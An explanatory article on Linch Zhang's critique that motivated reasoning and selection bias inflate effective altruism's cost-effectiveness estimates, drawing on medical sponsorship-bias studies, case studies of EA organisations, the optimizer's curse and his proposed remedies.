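# Linch Zhang's "The motivated reasoning critique of effective altruism"

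## What the post argues, and how estimates can lean without dishonesty

Effective altruism (EA) is a movement whose members try to find and fund the ways of doing the most good with given resources. Its causes range from global health and animal welfare to longtermism, the view that improving the long-run future is a key moral priority. Comparing such different projects requires a common measure, and the movement's characteristic tool is the cost-effectiveness analysis, which estimates how much good a project does per unit of money. To produce this estimate, an analyst usually multiplies uncertain inputs, such as how many people a programme reaches, how much each person benefits, how long the benefit lasts and how much of it would have happened anyway. Many EA organisations also write impact assessments, looser and less numerical evaluations of what they have achieved.

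On 14 September 2021 Linch Zhang, then a researcher at Rethink Priorities, a research organisation within the movement, published "The motivated reasoning critique of effective altruism" on the Effective Altruism Forum, the movement's main discussion site. He argued that such estimates probably lean toward the conclusions their makers would like to reach. He labelled the post "half-baked at best" and admitted to some hypocrisy in writing it, since he often distrusts critiques of EA and also distrusts arguments general enough to fit almost anything. His case has five claims, in this order:

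1. Motivated reasoning gets in the way of acquiring knowledge and forming reasoned opinions.
2. Selection bias in who makes which arguments makes that problem significantly worse.
3. Nobody should assume that EA is above these biases, and there are strong reasons to think that its incentives and institutions aggravate them.
4. What one can observe in EA fits a movement in which both biases are rampant.
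5. To the extent that the biases are real, the harm they do to reasoned opinion also seriously harms the project of doing good.

Zhang was more confident in some of the five claims than in others. The first two concern people in general, and he stated them with confidence. The third is mostly a prior, an expectation he thought a reasonable person should have before looking at the movement's record. He weakened the fourth in the body of the post, saying only that the limited data he had seen were consistent with widespread bias. This concerns how likely the data would be if bias were widespread, and is a much weaker claim than one about how likely widespread bias is. His critique was mainly about longtermism, community building and the search for new causes, and to a lesser extent animal welfare. He had not followed EA's work on global poverty closely enough to judge it, but he guessed that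 it had the same biases in a milder form.

### Shading the inputs

Zhang took his definition of motivated reasoning from the writer Julia Galef, who calls it "soldier mindset". People in this mindset put a disproportionate share of their effort into finding support for what they wish were true. A completely sincere analyst can do this, for example by checking a number again only when it is unwelcome.

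*Known Unknowns in Motivated Reasoning* (Hutmacher, Reichardt and Altenmüller, 2025), a review of the psychological literature, sets out two compatible accounts of much the same behaviour. In the first, people quickly accept information that suits them and pick apart information that doesn't. In the second, they change the kind of reasoning they use, for instance by choosing whichever comparison favours the conclusion they prefer. According to the review, people also want to keep seeing themselves as objective, which limits the process because they need reasons that look sound. A motivated analyst will therefore rarely pick an absurd input, and the bias has to stay within the range of defensible ones.

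Zhang's example, which fits that description closely, comes from a comment that a former consultant left under a blog post about conflicts of interest in science. In the 1990s the consultant wrote a cost-effectiveness analysis for a start-up that was developing a medical device. The company applied no pressure, and the contract let the consultant publish without showing the company anything first. But the work came with high pay, good dinners and trips to nice places. About a decade after the relationship ended, the consultant reread the article and saw that nearly every choice about the design and parameters had slightly favored the device. The article's "base case" was closer to a best case. Peer reviewers had missed this because each estimate was reasonable on its own. The consultant had missed it too, and had sincerely believed the work was objective.

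Such small biases matter because they compound. If an analyst multiplies ten inputs, each set 10% above its true value, the result is about 2.6 times the true figure (1.1 to the tenth power). A reviewer who checks the inputs one at a time will find little to object to, since hardly anyone knows such quantities to within 10%.

Honest errors of the same size partly cancel. If a coin toss decides whether each of ten inputs comes out 10% too high or 10% too low, the product is typically off by a factor of about 1.35, up or down. All ten errors favour the project only once in 1,024 tries. The gap widens with more inputs because, on a logarithmic scale, a consistent lean grows in proportion to the number of inputs and random error only with its square root. With twenty inputs, the 10% lean inflates the answer 6.7 times, while the coin tosses typically throw it off by a factor of about 1.5. Real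 analyses also contain sums, and inputs that hardly affect the answer, so these figures illustrate a mechanism and do not estimate the bias in any actual study. The mechanism is still a reason to check the direction of all the choices together.

It is easier to find that an estimate leans one way than to find out why. The consultant could diagnose motivated reasoning from memory, but an outsider faces two obstacles that Hutmacher and colleagues describe. First, people usually already believe what they want to be true. A researcher who scrutinises an encouraging study less may do so because she wants its conclusion to be true or because it fits her prior beliefs, and the behaviour looks the same either way, which researchers call observational equivalence. Some philosophers and psychologists even argue that it is rational to be harder on evidence that conflicts with well-founded beliefs. Second,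 measuring a deviation requires knowing what an unbiased answer would have been, and often nobody knows that.

In an experiment that the review describes, Celniker and Ditto tried to get around the first obstacle by asking participants separately whether they thought a policy was effective and whether they supported it. Participants then rated the methods of a fictitious study of the policy, and only some of them knew its results. Their wishes and prior beliefs both contributed to the bias. Even with this design, a critic could still object that people may believe a policy works because they support it, or support it because they believe it works.

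Zhang had no such evidence for EA. An impact assessment does not separately record what its author hoped and what its author already thought. Errors that all favoured the organisation would be good evidence of statistical bias, meaning error that leans one way on average, but only weak evidence of motive. The distinction matters a good deal to anyone who wants to fix the problem, though it may not matter much to a donor, since an estimate 2.6 times too high misdirects money whatever produced it.

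### Who studies a question, and who speaks

A body of opinion can lean even if every person in it reasons impeccably. Selection bias, as Zhang uses the term, is a distortion that arises because the people who study a question, or who speak about it, are not a fair sample of informed opinion. His illustration came from a friend in cryptocurrency trading, who had pointed out that the business plans of nearly all the start-ups entering the field make sense only if bitcoin has a good chance of rising about fivefold or more. People who doubt that will not found such companies. Anyone who asks the industry about bitcoin's prospects therefore hears from optimists, however carefully each of them has thought. (Zhang disclosed that cryptocurrency had briefly made up more than 90% of his own net worth.)

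He then imagined 100 smart people with unbiased but noisy views of what cryptocurrency is worth. If their views scatter around the truth in a bell curve, the average of all 100 will usually be within about a tenth of a standard deviation of the truth. But if only those whose views are more than one standard deviation above the truth speak up, we will hear from about 16 people, and their average view will be about 1.5 standard deviations too high.

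Listening to more of the 16 does not help, because it averages out their noise without reducing their lean. It may even make things worse, because the 16 differ among themselves less than half as much as the full hundred do and so give an impression of consensus. Zhang allowed that a few curmudgeons also speak up. If the two or so people whose views lie more than two standard deviations below the truth are included, the average heard is still about one standard deviation too high.

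People other than the speakers can do the filtering. Zhang listed funders who make profitable opinions more public, journals that prefer surprising or ideologically soothing results, the media, and hiring committees in universities and think tanks. He offered a toy model from politics in which all donations are anonymous, politicians honestly disagree, and money helps candidates win. The donors' preferred policies will then tend to prevail, much as if the donors had captured the regulators, even though no politician acted improperly.

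Zhang worried about a selection effect in EA, where most of the prominent arguments come from people who work at EA organisations or have close ties to them. They chose this work partly because they rated its value highly, and they also tell newcomers how valuable it is. Zhang included himself in this group. He believed, on what he took to be an independent assessment, that much of this work is quite valuable, and he had said so publicly, but he thought it would be dishonest for the community not to acknowledge the selection. He added that a lopsided membership does not by itself imply lopsided conclusions, because the trait that people are selected for has to affect the conclusion. If nearly all the movement's leaders shared an astrological sign, that would be odd, but it would have little bearing on their choice of causes.

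### What sponsorship does to medical estimates

One consultant's recollection cannot support a general claim, and Zhang offered no systematic evidence on the point, but medicine has some. Health economists publish thousands of estimates using the same measure, the extra cost of a treatment per quality-adjusted life year (QALY) it adds. One QALY is a year of life in full health. A lower cost per QALY favours the treatment's seller.

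Xie and Zhou (2022), in *Industry sponsorship bias in cost effectiveness analysis*, examined 8,192 cost-effectiveness analyses from a registry of work published between 1976 and 2021. Drug, device and biotechnology companies had wholly or partly paid for 2,437 of them. After adjustment for disease and study design, the sponsored analyses had about twice the odds of finding that a treatment cost less than $50,000 per QALY, and more than three times the odds of finding that it cost less than $150,000. Among the 5,877 analyses in which the new treatment was both more effective and more expensive, the cost per QALY was 33% lower when industry had paid (95% confidence interval 26% to 40%), so each dollar appeared to buy about one and a half times as much health. An analyst could produce a gap of that size by shifting each of ten multiplied inputs by roughly 4% in the treatment's favor.

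In the same study, the gap was significant in analyses built on models, which draw inputs from many sources and project them far ahead, but not in those built on patient data from a single trial. One would expect this if the bias enters through the choice of inputs, as in the consultant's story, and most of EA's estimates are built on models. The gap was also significant among studies that the registry's raters had scored above 3 on a quality scale from 0 to 7, so a good quality score gave readers little protection against bias.

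*Determinants of cost-effectiveness results of biological therapies for severe asthma* (2025), a more recent and much smaller comparison of 28 analyses, points in the same direction. The only characteristic significantly associated with a "not cost-effective" verdict was the absence of industry funding. The odds ratio was about 20, but that means little with so few studies.

Such comparisons cannot show whether companies shaded their estimates or were selective about which analyses to commission or publish. Companies may commission analyses mainly for their better products, or leave the disappointing ones unpublished. Xie and Zhou suspected the latter, as about 70% of published ratios fell below $50,000. Having two parties estimate the same thing is a cleaner test. In Canada, manufacturers of cancer drugs submit a model to a public review body, and a panel of independent economists reworks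 it. *Comparing Manufacturer Submitted and Pan-Canadian Oncology Drug Review Reanalysed Incremental Cost-Effectiveness Ratios* (Saluja, Jiao and colleagues, 2021) compared the results for 73 uses of such drugs. The manufacturer's cost per QALY was lower than the panel's low estimate in 52 cases and higher in 14. It was lower than the panel's high estimate in every case. The two sides largely agreed about costs but disagreed about how much good the drugs did. The most common complaint, in 50 of the 73 cases, was that the time horizon was too long for the patients concerned; in some models, cancer patients survived for an implausible 30 or 40 years.

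The tilt does not always come from the same inputs. In *Exploration of the difference in results of economic submissions* (2007), Chauhan, Miners and Fischer traced the gap between manufacturers and university assessors in British submissions to manufacturers assuming lower benefits for the rival treatment and lower costs for their own. A reader who checked only the input behind one country's tilt would have missed the problem in the other.

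The newest paired figures come from Japan. In *Investigation of Differences Between Manufacturers and Public Analyses in Health Technology Assessment*, Hirano, Yuasa and colleagues (2025) compare analyses of 31 drugs and 74 groups of patients. They report that manufacturers' analyses put 71.6% of the groups in the most favourable category of cost-effectiveness, while the public body's analyses put 43.2% there. The researchers, who include employees of Pfizer Japan and of the consultancy IQVIA, stress disagreements over method. For example, the public analysts were less willing to accept indirect comparisons for drugs against rare diseases, and QALYs may miss advantages such as convenience. These points are fair, but it is also fair to consider the interests of the people making them, much as Zhang argues.

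So estimates in medicine do lean, by enough to change decisions. How far this applies to EA is less clear. A drug company can gain a great deal from a favourable figure, and it may deliberately submit an optimistic model because it knows reviewers will mark the figure down. EA's analysts have salaries, friendships and a sense of purpose at stake, and these motives differ in kind and perhaps in strength. The medical studies support Zhang's first two claims, but the third and fourth need evidence from EA itself.

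Zhang argued that EA depends on truth more than most projects do, because its members try to compare things as different as malaria prevention and voting reform, where common sense offers little guidance. He also answered two arguments that motivated reasoning exists in EA but doesn't matter much. The first is that many other errors may matter just as much, but he found it very implausible that more than ten do. The second is that motivated errors may happen to be harmless, as a preference for statements that rhyme might be. He replied that they affect the judgements EA most needs to get right, about where to give and where to work. Both answers are judgements of plausibility, and he gave no data for either.

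The objection he thought strongest was that readers can simply discount for a known bias. He replied that discounting takes effort and works only if the bias is uniform or at least highly predictable. The Canadian results suggest he was right to doubt this solution. Applying the same discount to every estimate would have improved the 52 that were more favourable than the panel's low figure, but penalised the 14 that were already more cautious than that figure.

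### Why Zhang expected EA to be prone

For his third claim Zhang began from the wider world. His impression was that almost every group which sees itself as doing good, from public health bodies to vegan advocates, fails to seek the truth and suffers for it, so EA would have to be exceptional to escape. He then named three conditions that make motivated reasoning worse in a community, each with a contrasting pair:

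- Strong ideological reasons to believe an answer before the search begins, as in the modelling of climate change or of coronavirus lockdowns, and unlike pure mathematics.
- Poor or infrequent feedback and weak incentives to be right. Brand consultants work under this condition; salespeople, who soon learn whether they have sold anything, do not.
- Insularity, meaning little contact with dissenting outsiders whom the group respects. A presidential cabinet is more exposed to this than a parliament.

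Zhang wrote that EA is on the wrong side of all three conditions. He said this in a single sentence and did not argue for each condition separately.

The research that Hutmacher and colleagues review gives the feedback condition the most direct support. Motivated reasoning seems to be especially common where information is ambiguous, and it weakens where reality would soon contradict it. For example, people have little reason to convince themselves they are gifted athletes if the next race will settle the matter. Experimenters have also reduced it somewhat by telling people about their own bias and by rewarding accuracy. The ideological condition has support as well, since people defend a belief harder the more central it is to their identity, and the belief that EA works is presumably quite central for someone who has built a career on EA. But the conditions do not hold equally across the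 movement. A charity that hands out bed nets can learn within a few years whether fewer children are dying, while a project meant to improve the next century can't find out that soon whether it worked. The feedback condition therefore applies most strongly to longtermism, the part of EA that Zhang mainly had in mind.

Zhang conceded that his list was unbalanced because it left out the features in EA's favor. He named one of them, a culture of relatively open, frequent and vigorous debate. After an estimated 10 to 20 minutes of introspection, he still thought the important features counted against EA on balance, and he invited readers to make their own lists.

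One commenter argued that EA does well on the ideological condition for most questions, because members earn social status and Forum votes by making good arguments against views that are common in the movement. The commenter considered this unusual among communities, but conceded that people who want to keep working on a cause have some incentive to find it promising.

Zhang replied with examples from his own thinking. He said he had strong ideological reasons to believe that a person can predictably do a lot of good. He tended to assume that things that are good for one reason are also good for others. He thought he had once accepted too easily that extra spending does not make people happier, a convenient belief for anyone who plans to give money away. To a lesser extent, he was inclined to think that doing good requires whatever he and his friends happen to be good at, such as being clever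 and making money.

The two were talking partly about different beliefs. Giving dissenters status is a check on claims that members openly dispute, such as whether one intervention beats another, and few of the groups Zhang compares EA to reward dissent as EA does. It is a much weaker check on his own examples, which are assumptions that people tend to hold already when they join and that a critic inside the movement is likely to share.

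## The evidence from EA organisations, and what else could explain it

Zhang drew two predictions from his suspicion that motivated reasoning is common in EA. First, red-teaming, the deliberate search for errors in a piece of work, should mostly turn up errors that favour the conclusion the organisation wanted. Second, when someone redoes a cost-effectiveness analysis or impact assessment more carefully, the estimate should usually fall. The direction of the errors matters because every estimate has some.

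Zhang had no time to check all of EA's analyses or a representative sample, so he claimed only that the cases he knew were consistent with widespread bias. Such consistency can be very weak evidence. Suppose cases like his would turn up 90% of the time if bias were widespread and 80% of the time if it were not. Someone who thought widespread bias was 50% likely should then raise that estimate to about 53% after seeing them. How strongly his cases support widespread bias therefore depends on how well other explanations fit them.

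### Career changes at 80,000 Hours

80,000 Hours advises people on how to do more good with their careers. Its impact depends on what would have happened without it. At the time of its December 2018 review, its staff rated each "plan change" they recorded 1, 10, 100 or 1,000, according to how much extra good they expected their advice to produce. 80,000 Hours reported 20 changes rated 100 and one rated 1,000. It had spent about 0.45 years of staff time per 100 points, and it judged that a typical change rated 100 was worth at least a year of work as useful as its own staff's. By that estimate, the benefits were worth more than double the staff time spent.

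The staff had reduced the credit they gave 80,000 Hours for changes, sometimes by 80% or more, to allow for the chance that the person would have switched anyway, or a few years later. Ajeya Cotra, an analyst at Open Philanthropy, then asked some of the people behind the top changes more detailed questions. Open Philanthropy was the largest EA-aligned funder and became Coefficient Giving in November 2025. Some of the people Cotra questioned said 80,000 Hours had played a significantly smaller role than the review reported. She estimated that the review had overstated the organisation's impact on the tracked changes by a factor of two.

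Halving the benefit leaves about half a year of useful work for 0.45 years of staff time, which is close to breaking even. The review also included a more generous measure, in which donors and researchers typically valued getting someone into one of these roles several years sooner at $1 million to $3 million. The cash cost was about $45,000, so half that value would still be a very good return. But the organisation warned that this method might overstate its impact.

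80,000 Hours accepted the criticism. In *Our mistakes*, a public list that it updated until early 2023, the staff called this the most important mistake they found out about in 2019. They had been too optimistic about how easily advice changes a career, especially for people with existing ties to EA, whom others in the movement might have helped anyway. Five career changes once rated 100 or more failed a new, stricter standard. The staff also concluded that their confused treatment of opportunity costs had probably pushed the estimates up. But they had let the standard for a rating of 10 drift upward in 2018, which made that year's count about 20% too low.

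Both of Zhang's predictions hold here, with that one exception. The staff had often taken users' word for what the advice had done. Users may well give generous answers when the adviser who helped them asks, so some of the bias could have started with them. Still, one would expect someone who hopes an answer is true to believe it this readily.

The organisation then spent about a year of one person's time on new evaluation systems. In the next revisions, reported in *80,000 Hours Annual Review*, its chief executive, Benjamin Todd (2021), lowered his estimate of plan changes per staff member by 20% for 2018–2019 and raised it for 2016–2017. Two revisions are too few to show that the earlier lean has disappeared, and outsiders can't easily check whether it has. In a discussion under *80,000 Hours spin out announcement and fundraising*, a staff member explained that the organisation can't share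 much of its impact data because it contains personal details or comes from other people's analyses.

### The value of a pledge

Giving What We Can asks its members to pledge at least 10% of their income to effective charities. In *Please support Giving What We Can this Spring* (2015), the organisation gave $60 as a realistic estimate of what each dollar it spent would eventually move to such charities. That December, Hutchinson (2015), in *Giving What We Can needs your help this Christmas!*, put the figure at $103, which became $104 after staff found an out-of-date input. A surviving copy of the Giving What We Can spreadsheet, which readers could use to try their own assumptions, gives $77. The steps are these:

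| Step | Input | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| Lifetime pledges made in 2009–2014 | | $344.3 million |
| Remove members who leave or go silent | 4.8% a year | $122.2 million |
| Discount later donations | 3.5% a year | $69.4 million |
| Adjust for members giving more than they pledged | × 1.17 | $81.2 million |
| Keep only money not given otherwise | 51% | $41.4 million |
| Count money outside top charities at half value | 54% of donations | $30.2 million |
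| Add credit for redirecting other donations | | $43.4 million |

Dividing the last figure by costs of $563,000 gives the ratio of 77 to 1.

Zhang took this example and the 80,000 Hours one from Alexander Gordon-Brown, and he had not read either organisation's assessments carefully. He saw three problems with this example. The first was the discount rate of 3.5%, which came from the British government's guidance on public spending. EA donors could not borrow at so low a rate and could expect higher returns from the stock market. Around the same time, EA organisations estimated that they should discount later donations by about 10% to 20% a year.

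In a simple illustration, which is not the organisation's own model, the first donation is $1, made a year from now, and donations then shrink by 5% a year as members leave but never end. Their value today is $1 divided by the sum of the discount rate and the attrition rate. This is 1/0.085, or about $11.80, at a discount rate of 3.5%, and 1/0.20, or $5, at 15%. The lower rate makes the same donations look about 2.4 times as valuable.

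But 3.5% was close to the 4% used by GiveWell, a charity evaluator known for its caution. Sanjay Joshi breaks GiveWell's rate down into 1.7 percentage points for improving circumstances, 0.9 for compounding benefits other than money and 1.4 for uncertainty. Such a rate compares benefits to poor people in different years, whereas the rates Zhang preferred compare what a growing movement can do with a dollar now and later. An analyst could defend either kind of rate, so bias could affect the choice unnoticed, but the choice alone is poor evidence of bias.

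Zhang's second objection is that the calculation applies one attrition rate to all members and then counts only the share of donations that would not have happened otherwise. The people who needed persuading are probably more likely to leave than those who would have given anyway. If the two groups are equal in size, and 2% of the already committed and 8% of the persuaded leave each year, the average is still about 5%. But at the 3.5% discount rate in the illustration above, a persuaded member's donations are worth about a quarter less than they would be at the average attrition rate.

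His third objection was that an annual attrition rate of 5% had proved too optimistic. Donors had already raised this in 2015. One commented on Hutchinson's appeal that only about 41% of the 386 members who joined before 2014 could be shown to have kept their pledge. Hutchinson answered that many members gave without recording it, and that the attrition rate was meant to count only those who stopped for good. Giving What We Can was similarly unsure in its review of giving in 2014, estimating that between 45% and 80% of members had fulfilled their pledge.

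The staff were fairly open about how fragile the ratio was. In the spring, a donor suggested that because incomes rise over a career, more of the giving comes late and loses more to discounting and attrition. A staff member reran the numbers and got 44 to 1 instead of 60 to 1. He thought 44 to 1 was too low, because members tended to underestimate their future earnings. In December he guessed that the ratio would settle between 20 and 60 to 1 as the organisation hired more people.

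Later estimates are lower, which fits Zhang's second prediction. The 2015 spreadsheet values each member at $54,096. A more recent estimate by Giving What We Can values the average pledge at $21,755, or $8,990 on conservative assumptions, and these are 2022 dollars, which buy less. But the two estimates use different methods, and the membership has changed. *GWWC's giving multiplier*, a later analysis of donation records, found that early pledgers give more than later ones, so the average would have fallen somewhat even if the 2015 figure had been right. It also found that each group of pledgers gave about the same amount each year, because rising incomes roughly made up for those who left. Zhang may therefore be right that too many members leave, even though the 2015 model, in which donations shrink by nearly 5% a year, was too cautious about how much members would give in total.

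### Three cases with less to measure

Zhang drew on John Halstead's 2018 criticism of cost-effectiveness analyses by Animal Charity Evaluators (ACE), which recommends charities that help animals. He noted that the errors made the charities look too good much more often than too bad. He thought it very plausible that ACE's researchers had wanted animal charities to have a very high impact. He felt it was unfair to hold old mistakes against ACE, but he would not assume, without evidence, that its research had improved much.

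ACE did change its methods. According to *Some updates to our charity evaluation process 2019* (2019), ACE added new dimensions to some criteria in 2018 and, from 2019, gave each charity an overall rating on each of seven criteria. The ratings make ACE's judgements easier to read, but readers can't tell from them whether the judgements are biased. Cost-effectiveness is only one of the criteria, so a critic like Halstead has fewer numbers to check.

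The fourth case concerns meat grown from animal cells. The Good Food Institute, which promotes alternatives to conventional meat, helped pay the consultancy CE Delft to study whether mass production could be affordable. CE Delft's findings were much more positive than those of an earlier study by David Humbird, which Open Philanthropy had funded directly and Zhang considered more careful. Zhang thought the contrast fit both motivated reasoning and selection bias.

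As in the Canadian drug reviews, two parties modelled the same product, but here no public body settled on a better figure. Neither study is a reanalysis of the other, and we can't tell from the gap between them which is further from the truth. EA-aligned money also paid for Humbird's pessimistic study, whose answer many of the funder's allies would not have wanted. Anyone who counts CE Delft's optimism against the movement should therefore count Humbird's study in its favour. Zhang left the example in place, but eleven days after publishing the post he added a note saying that he had since spent significant time on both studies in his professional work, and linked to a comparison with some tentative conclusions.

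Development economists at the research organisation IDinsight started Giving Green, which recommends climate charities. EA members quickly took it up, some donated on its advice, and *The Atlantic* and Vox covered it favourably. A critic on the Forum then reported that they could not agree with any of the original recommendations they had investigated. Zhang had not checked the critic's sources, but he judged Giving Green's research mediocre at best.

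He did not hold a new organisation's mistakes against it. What he found suspicious was how easily the community had accepted them, and he suspected that people were glad to have a climate charity to recommend that didn't sound weird. To test this, one would need an equally weak analysis with an unwelcome conclusion, to see whether it spread as easily. Zhang had no such comparison. (His main longtermist example, a review of the Alliance to Feed the Earth in Disasters, did at least compare two sets of numbers, and the reviewer's were lower.)

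### Verdicts against an organisation's own work

Zhang also wrote that, to the best of his knowledge, internal cost-effectiveness analyses rarely if ever have negative results. A commenter offered a counterexample, the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), which runs workshops on clear thinking. In 2012 it focused on teaching EA members to reason fluently with probabilities and to follow the advice in the Sequences, a long series of essays on rationality. CFAR saw that this had little effect and, after much trial and error, dropped large parts of the curriculum. It had also run a randomised trial with disappointing results, but the commenter doubted that this was the main reason for the change. The staff seem mostly to have had the impression that the curriculum's results weren't good enough.

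80,000 Hours provides two more examples. According to its review of 2023 to mid-2025, it paused its headhunting service in January 2021, eight months before Zhang's post, partly because early data suggested that the service was less cost-effective than one-on-one advice. In 2025, after it had spent $4.8 million on advertising over two and a half years, an internal analysis found that attracting especially promising users this way cost more than hoped. The organisation decided to cut marketing from about $3 million a year to about $1 million. The same review says it is framed more positively than it would otherwise have been, partly because challenges are harder to write about clearly.

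These cases refute a strong version of Zhang's claim, that EA organisations never find fault with their own work, but they don't refute a narrower one. CFAR gave up a curriculum and 80,000 Hours gave up some of its programmes, but neither concluded that donors should put their money elsewhere. People can drop a programme and keep their jobs and their belief in the organisation. CFAR also changed its mind so quietly that, in the commenter's view, most EA members who discovered it after about 2014 underestimate how wrong its first strategy was.

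### Noise, weak organisations and the optimizer's curse

If errors were pure noise, about half of them would favour the organisation. Most of the errors in Zhang's cases do, which would be strong evidence against noise if he had chosen his cases at random, but he did not. If people redid twenty estimates and a coin toss decided whether each went up or down, about ten would go down, and anyone looking for five inflated estimates would find them.

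When Zhang shared *The motivated reasoning critique of effective altruism* on LessWrong, a related discussion site, he described his own evidence as "selection biased by my desire to find evidence". When a commenter on the EA Forum raised the same problem, he agreed and added that the post's theoretical parts were stronger than its empirical ones. He thought readers should conclude that there is strong evidence of some motivated reasoning in EA, and some probability that it is common.

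Another commenter suggested a simpler explanation, that some EA organisations aren't very good. Zhang replied that incompetence should produce mistakes in both directions, but that he expected to find fewer unfavourable mistakes than favourable ones, though he called this an empirical question.

His answer is too quick, because careless errors can fall mostly in one direction without anyone wanting them to. An impact estimate usually starts from a large gross figure, and most of the refinements are deductions. Giving What We Can started from $344 million in pledges and ended with $43 million. An analyst who forgets a step, or does it crudely, will therefore tend to overestimate. Several of 80,000 Hours' errors were of this kind, such as deducting too little for what would have happened anyway. Analysts can forget benefits too, and both organisations left some out, including the people who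 would join or change careers later because of past work. But it is easier to overlook a deduction than the main benefit an organisation exists to provide.

The third rival explanation is the optimizer's curse, which means that the options that look best tend to have been overestimated, even when every estimate was unbiased. Zhang raised it himself in the comments and said he had cut it from the post. He imagined an organisation that estimates the value of 20 possible interventions and carries out the two with the highest estimates. An intervention can reach the top because it is good or because its estimate happened to be too high, and usually both contribute.

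If true values and errors both follow bell curves with the same spread, the estimates vary about 1.41 times (√2) as much as the true values. The best two of 20 draws from a bell curve lie on average about 1.64 standard deviations above the mean, so the two chosen interventions look about 1.64 × 1.41, or 2.3, standard deviations of true value better than average. Merit and error contribute equally to this lead, so the interventions are really only about 1.2 standard deviations better. They are still good choices, but a critic who examines them will find that the estimates were far too high. The other 18 estimates are slightly too low on average, but nobody red-teams them because those interventions were never carried out.

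The curse explains some of Zhang's cases better than others. Cotra followed up some of 80,000 Hours' top plan changes, which staff had picked from more than 2,000. The highest ratings in a group that large would tend to fall on a second look even if staff had rated every change impartially. The curse is a weaker explanation for Giving What We Can's discount rate, which applied to every member, and for 80,000 Hours' confusion about opportunity costs.

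Zhang thought that formal modelling or a more qualitative assessment could probably distinguish the curse from motivated reasoning. A commenter, David Johnston, suggested looking at how an organisation revises its own estimate when it reviews it. If the curse caused the error, the new estimate should move toward the truth, though perhaps only a little, because people are slow to revise their judgements. Motivated reasoning should instead move it toward what the organisation would like to be true, or toward a mixture of the two. In the example above, an honest but stubborn reviewer might lower 2.3 to 2.0, while a motivated one might find new reasons to leave it at 2.3 or raise it.

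The test works best where someone can eventually learn the truth, and in most of these cases nobody has. The 2019 correction at 80,000 Hours went against what its staff would have liked, which is evidence that they were not reasoning toward a desired answer by then. It is weaker evidence about how they made the original estimate, and they began the correction only after a funder's analyst questioned their users.

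## The proposed remedies and how the community responded

Zhang proposed eight remedies, which would change who joins the movement and where members work, who evaluates its organisations, how those organisations treat dissent, how individuals reason, and how openly members argue. He was not very confident that he had found the right problem, and even less confident in his solutions, because many earlier attempts to fix systematic problems in EA had failed.

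### The eight remedies

Three of the remedies concern membership. Zhang wanted to train newcomers in scepticism, perhaps by introducing them to EA through red-teaming, because they haven't yet spent years on the movement's projects. He also wanted EA to put more money, talented staff and prestige into recruiting altruistic people with extremely high standards of reasoning, and people whose backgrounds and worldviews are unusual in EA. As a "maybe", he suggested encouraging more members to consider jobs outside EA, because so many of the most committed members work in a small and unusual set of organisations.

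Zhang hesitated over the last suggestion because he strongly believed that most people who can work at core EA organisations do a lot more good there than they otherwise would. He may have been right, but he worked at such an organisation himself and had just argued that people who choose these jobs are likely to overrate them.

The recruitment remedy has a similar weakness, since someone has to decide which newcomers reason well. One commenter noted that people often judge each other's reasoning by how much they agree on important topics. Members might, for example, dismiss a newcomer as naive for being too sure about a hard question, and then notice that everyone in EA they don't consider naive is unsure about it. Recruiting for high standards in this way would make the selection bias worse.

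Zhang proposed that the community pay relatively independent people to assess its central organisations, and give those people social support. He thought the organisations themselves, or people close to them, did too many of the assessments. His list of 13 candidates for assessment included GiveWell, 80,000 Hours and his own employer.

Zhang left out Open Philanthropy because nearly every organisation and researcher in EA depended so heavily on its money that he thought it unrealistic to expect independent criticism of it. A commenter who worked there said its staff still made many cost-effectiveness analyses internally, and another suggested that publishing more of them would set a good example. Zhang guessed that Open Philanthropy was better at this than other EA organisations, because its people were more competent and had less pride invested in particular projects. Outsiders can't test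 that guess without seeing the analyses, so the remedy is weakest for the organisation whose errors would misdirect the most money.

Zhang wanted managers to reward dissent within their organisations. He said he had benefited from Rethink Priorities' critical internal reviews, which were "sometimes harsh, usually fair". But he expected employees to have blind spots about whether their organisation's whole strategy makes sense. When CFAR and 80,000 Hours dropped programmes, their staff gave up a method but kept the mission, which fits this expectation.

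Zhang also asked individuals to work on their own motivated reasoning, which he thought would improve their research and career decisions. He did not want this to be the main defence, because he generally distrusts appeals to individual sacrifice as a solution to institutional problems. One commenter doubted that most people could do it, because some motivated beliefs are "load-bearing". A person who needs to believe that their work is valuable may be unable to accept good evidence that it is worthless. The commenter thought that overcoming this takes more disagreeableness and paranoia than a casual EA group can sustain.

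Another commenter suggested that people who know they are biased should follow common-sense morality and form close, trusting relationships with people who disagree with them. Zhang was suspicious of relying too much on common sense, which he thought would justify complacency in a world where foreseeable moral catastrophes are likely.

Zhang's last two remedies were to preserve EA's culture of open and vigorous debate, and to lean toward discussing important ideas and strategies in public. He considered that culture one of the main reasons motivated reasoning had not become much worse. He accepted that there may be good reasons to keep some discussions private.

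### Adjusting for an organisation's motives

If these reforms fail, readers can still try to correct the estimates themselves, for example by dividing them all by the same number. This does little for a donor choosing between EA projects, because it leaves their order unchanged. Suppose charity A does 8 units of good per dollar but reports 20, while charity B does 12 but reports 15. If the donor halves both figures, A still looks better, at 10 against 7.5, even though B does more good. The discount helps only when the donor compares EA projects with something outside EA whose estimates aren't inflated.

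Johnston proposed a more selective adjustment, in which readers would work out what an organisation wants besides informing people accurately, and then discount the parts of its judgements that serve those aims. If an organisation wants to attract donors, readers would heavily discount its claims about its own impact, but would discount an admission that a programme had failed little or not at all. Johnston thought this would be hard to carry out and would cause a lot of offence, since it obstructs what people at the organisation are trying to do, and people react badly to being told that they believe something because it suits them.

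He also said that a proper version would require readers to define an organisation's desired conclusion precisely enough to tell whether an error leans toward it. They would also need signs of bias other than the direction of errors, and a way to decide how large a discount each sign justifies. Nobody in the discussion supplied these, and Zhang replied only that the ideas were worth pondering. In the post, Zhang had already said that adjustment has substantial downsides and that nobody can fully predict the size of the bias.

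Adjusting estimates can also penalise organisations for being open. The main longtermist estimate in Zhang's post came from the Alliance to Feed the Earth in Disasters (ALLFED), which studies how to feed people after a global catastrophe. The reviewer who had lowered ALLFED's numbers wrote in the comments that its staff were not "uniquely terrible, but rather uniquely transparent", and that even the lower estimate of their impact was pretty large. Zhang added the remark about transparency to his post. If readers mark down only the organisations whose errors they can see, an organisation can protect its reputation by publishing no numbers.

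### Objections to the remedies

One commenter argued that some bias is useful, because every great new initiative starts without a clear cost-effectiveness calculation and needs a leader whose conviction goes beyond the evidence. Such a leader may have insights that are hard to verify or even to put into words. Demands for analysis and dissent could stop good projects early and help mediocre leaders who have mediocre numbers to show. The commenter preferred to choose good leaders, hold the organisations that govern the community to extraordinarily high standards, and let separate causes grow, expecting some to fail. The commenter admitted that the failures would be hard to close, because non-profits tend to perpetuate themselves.

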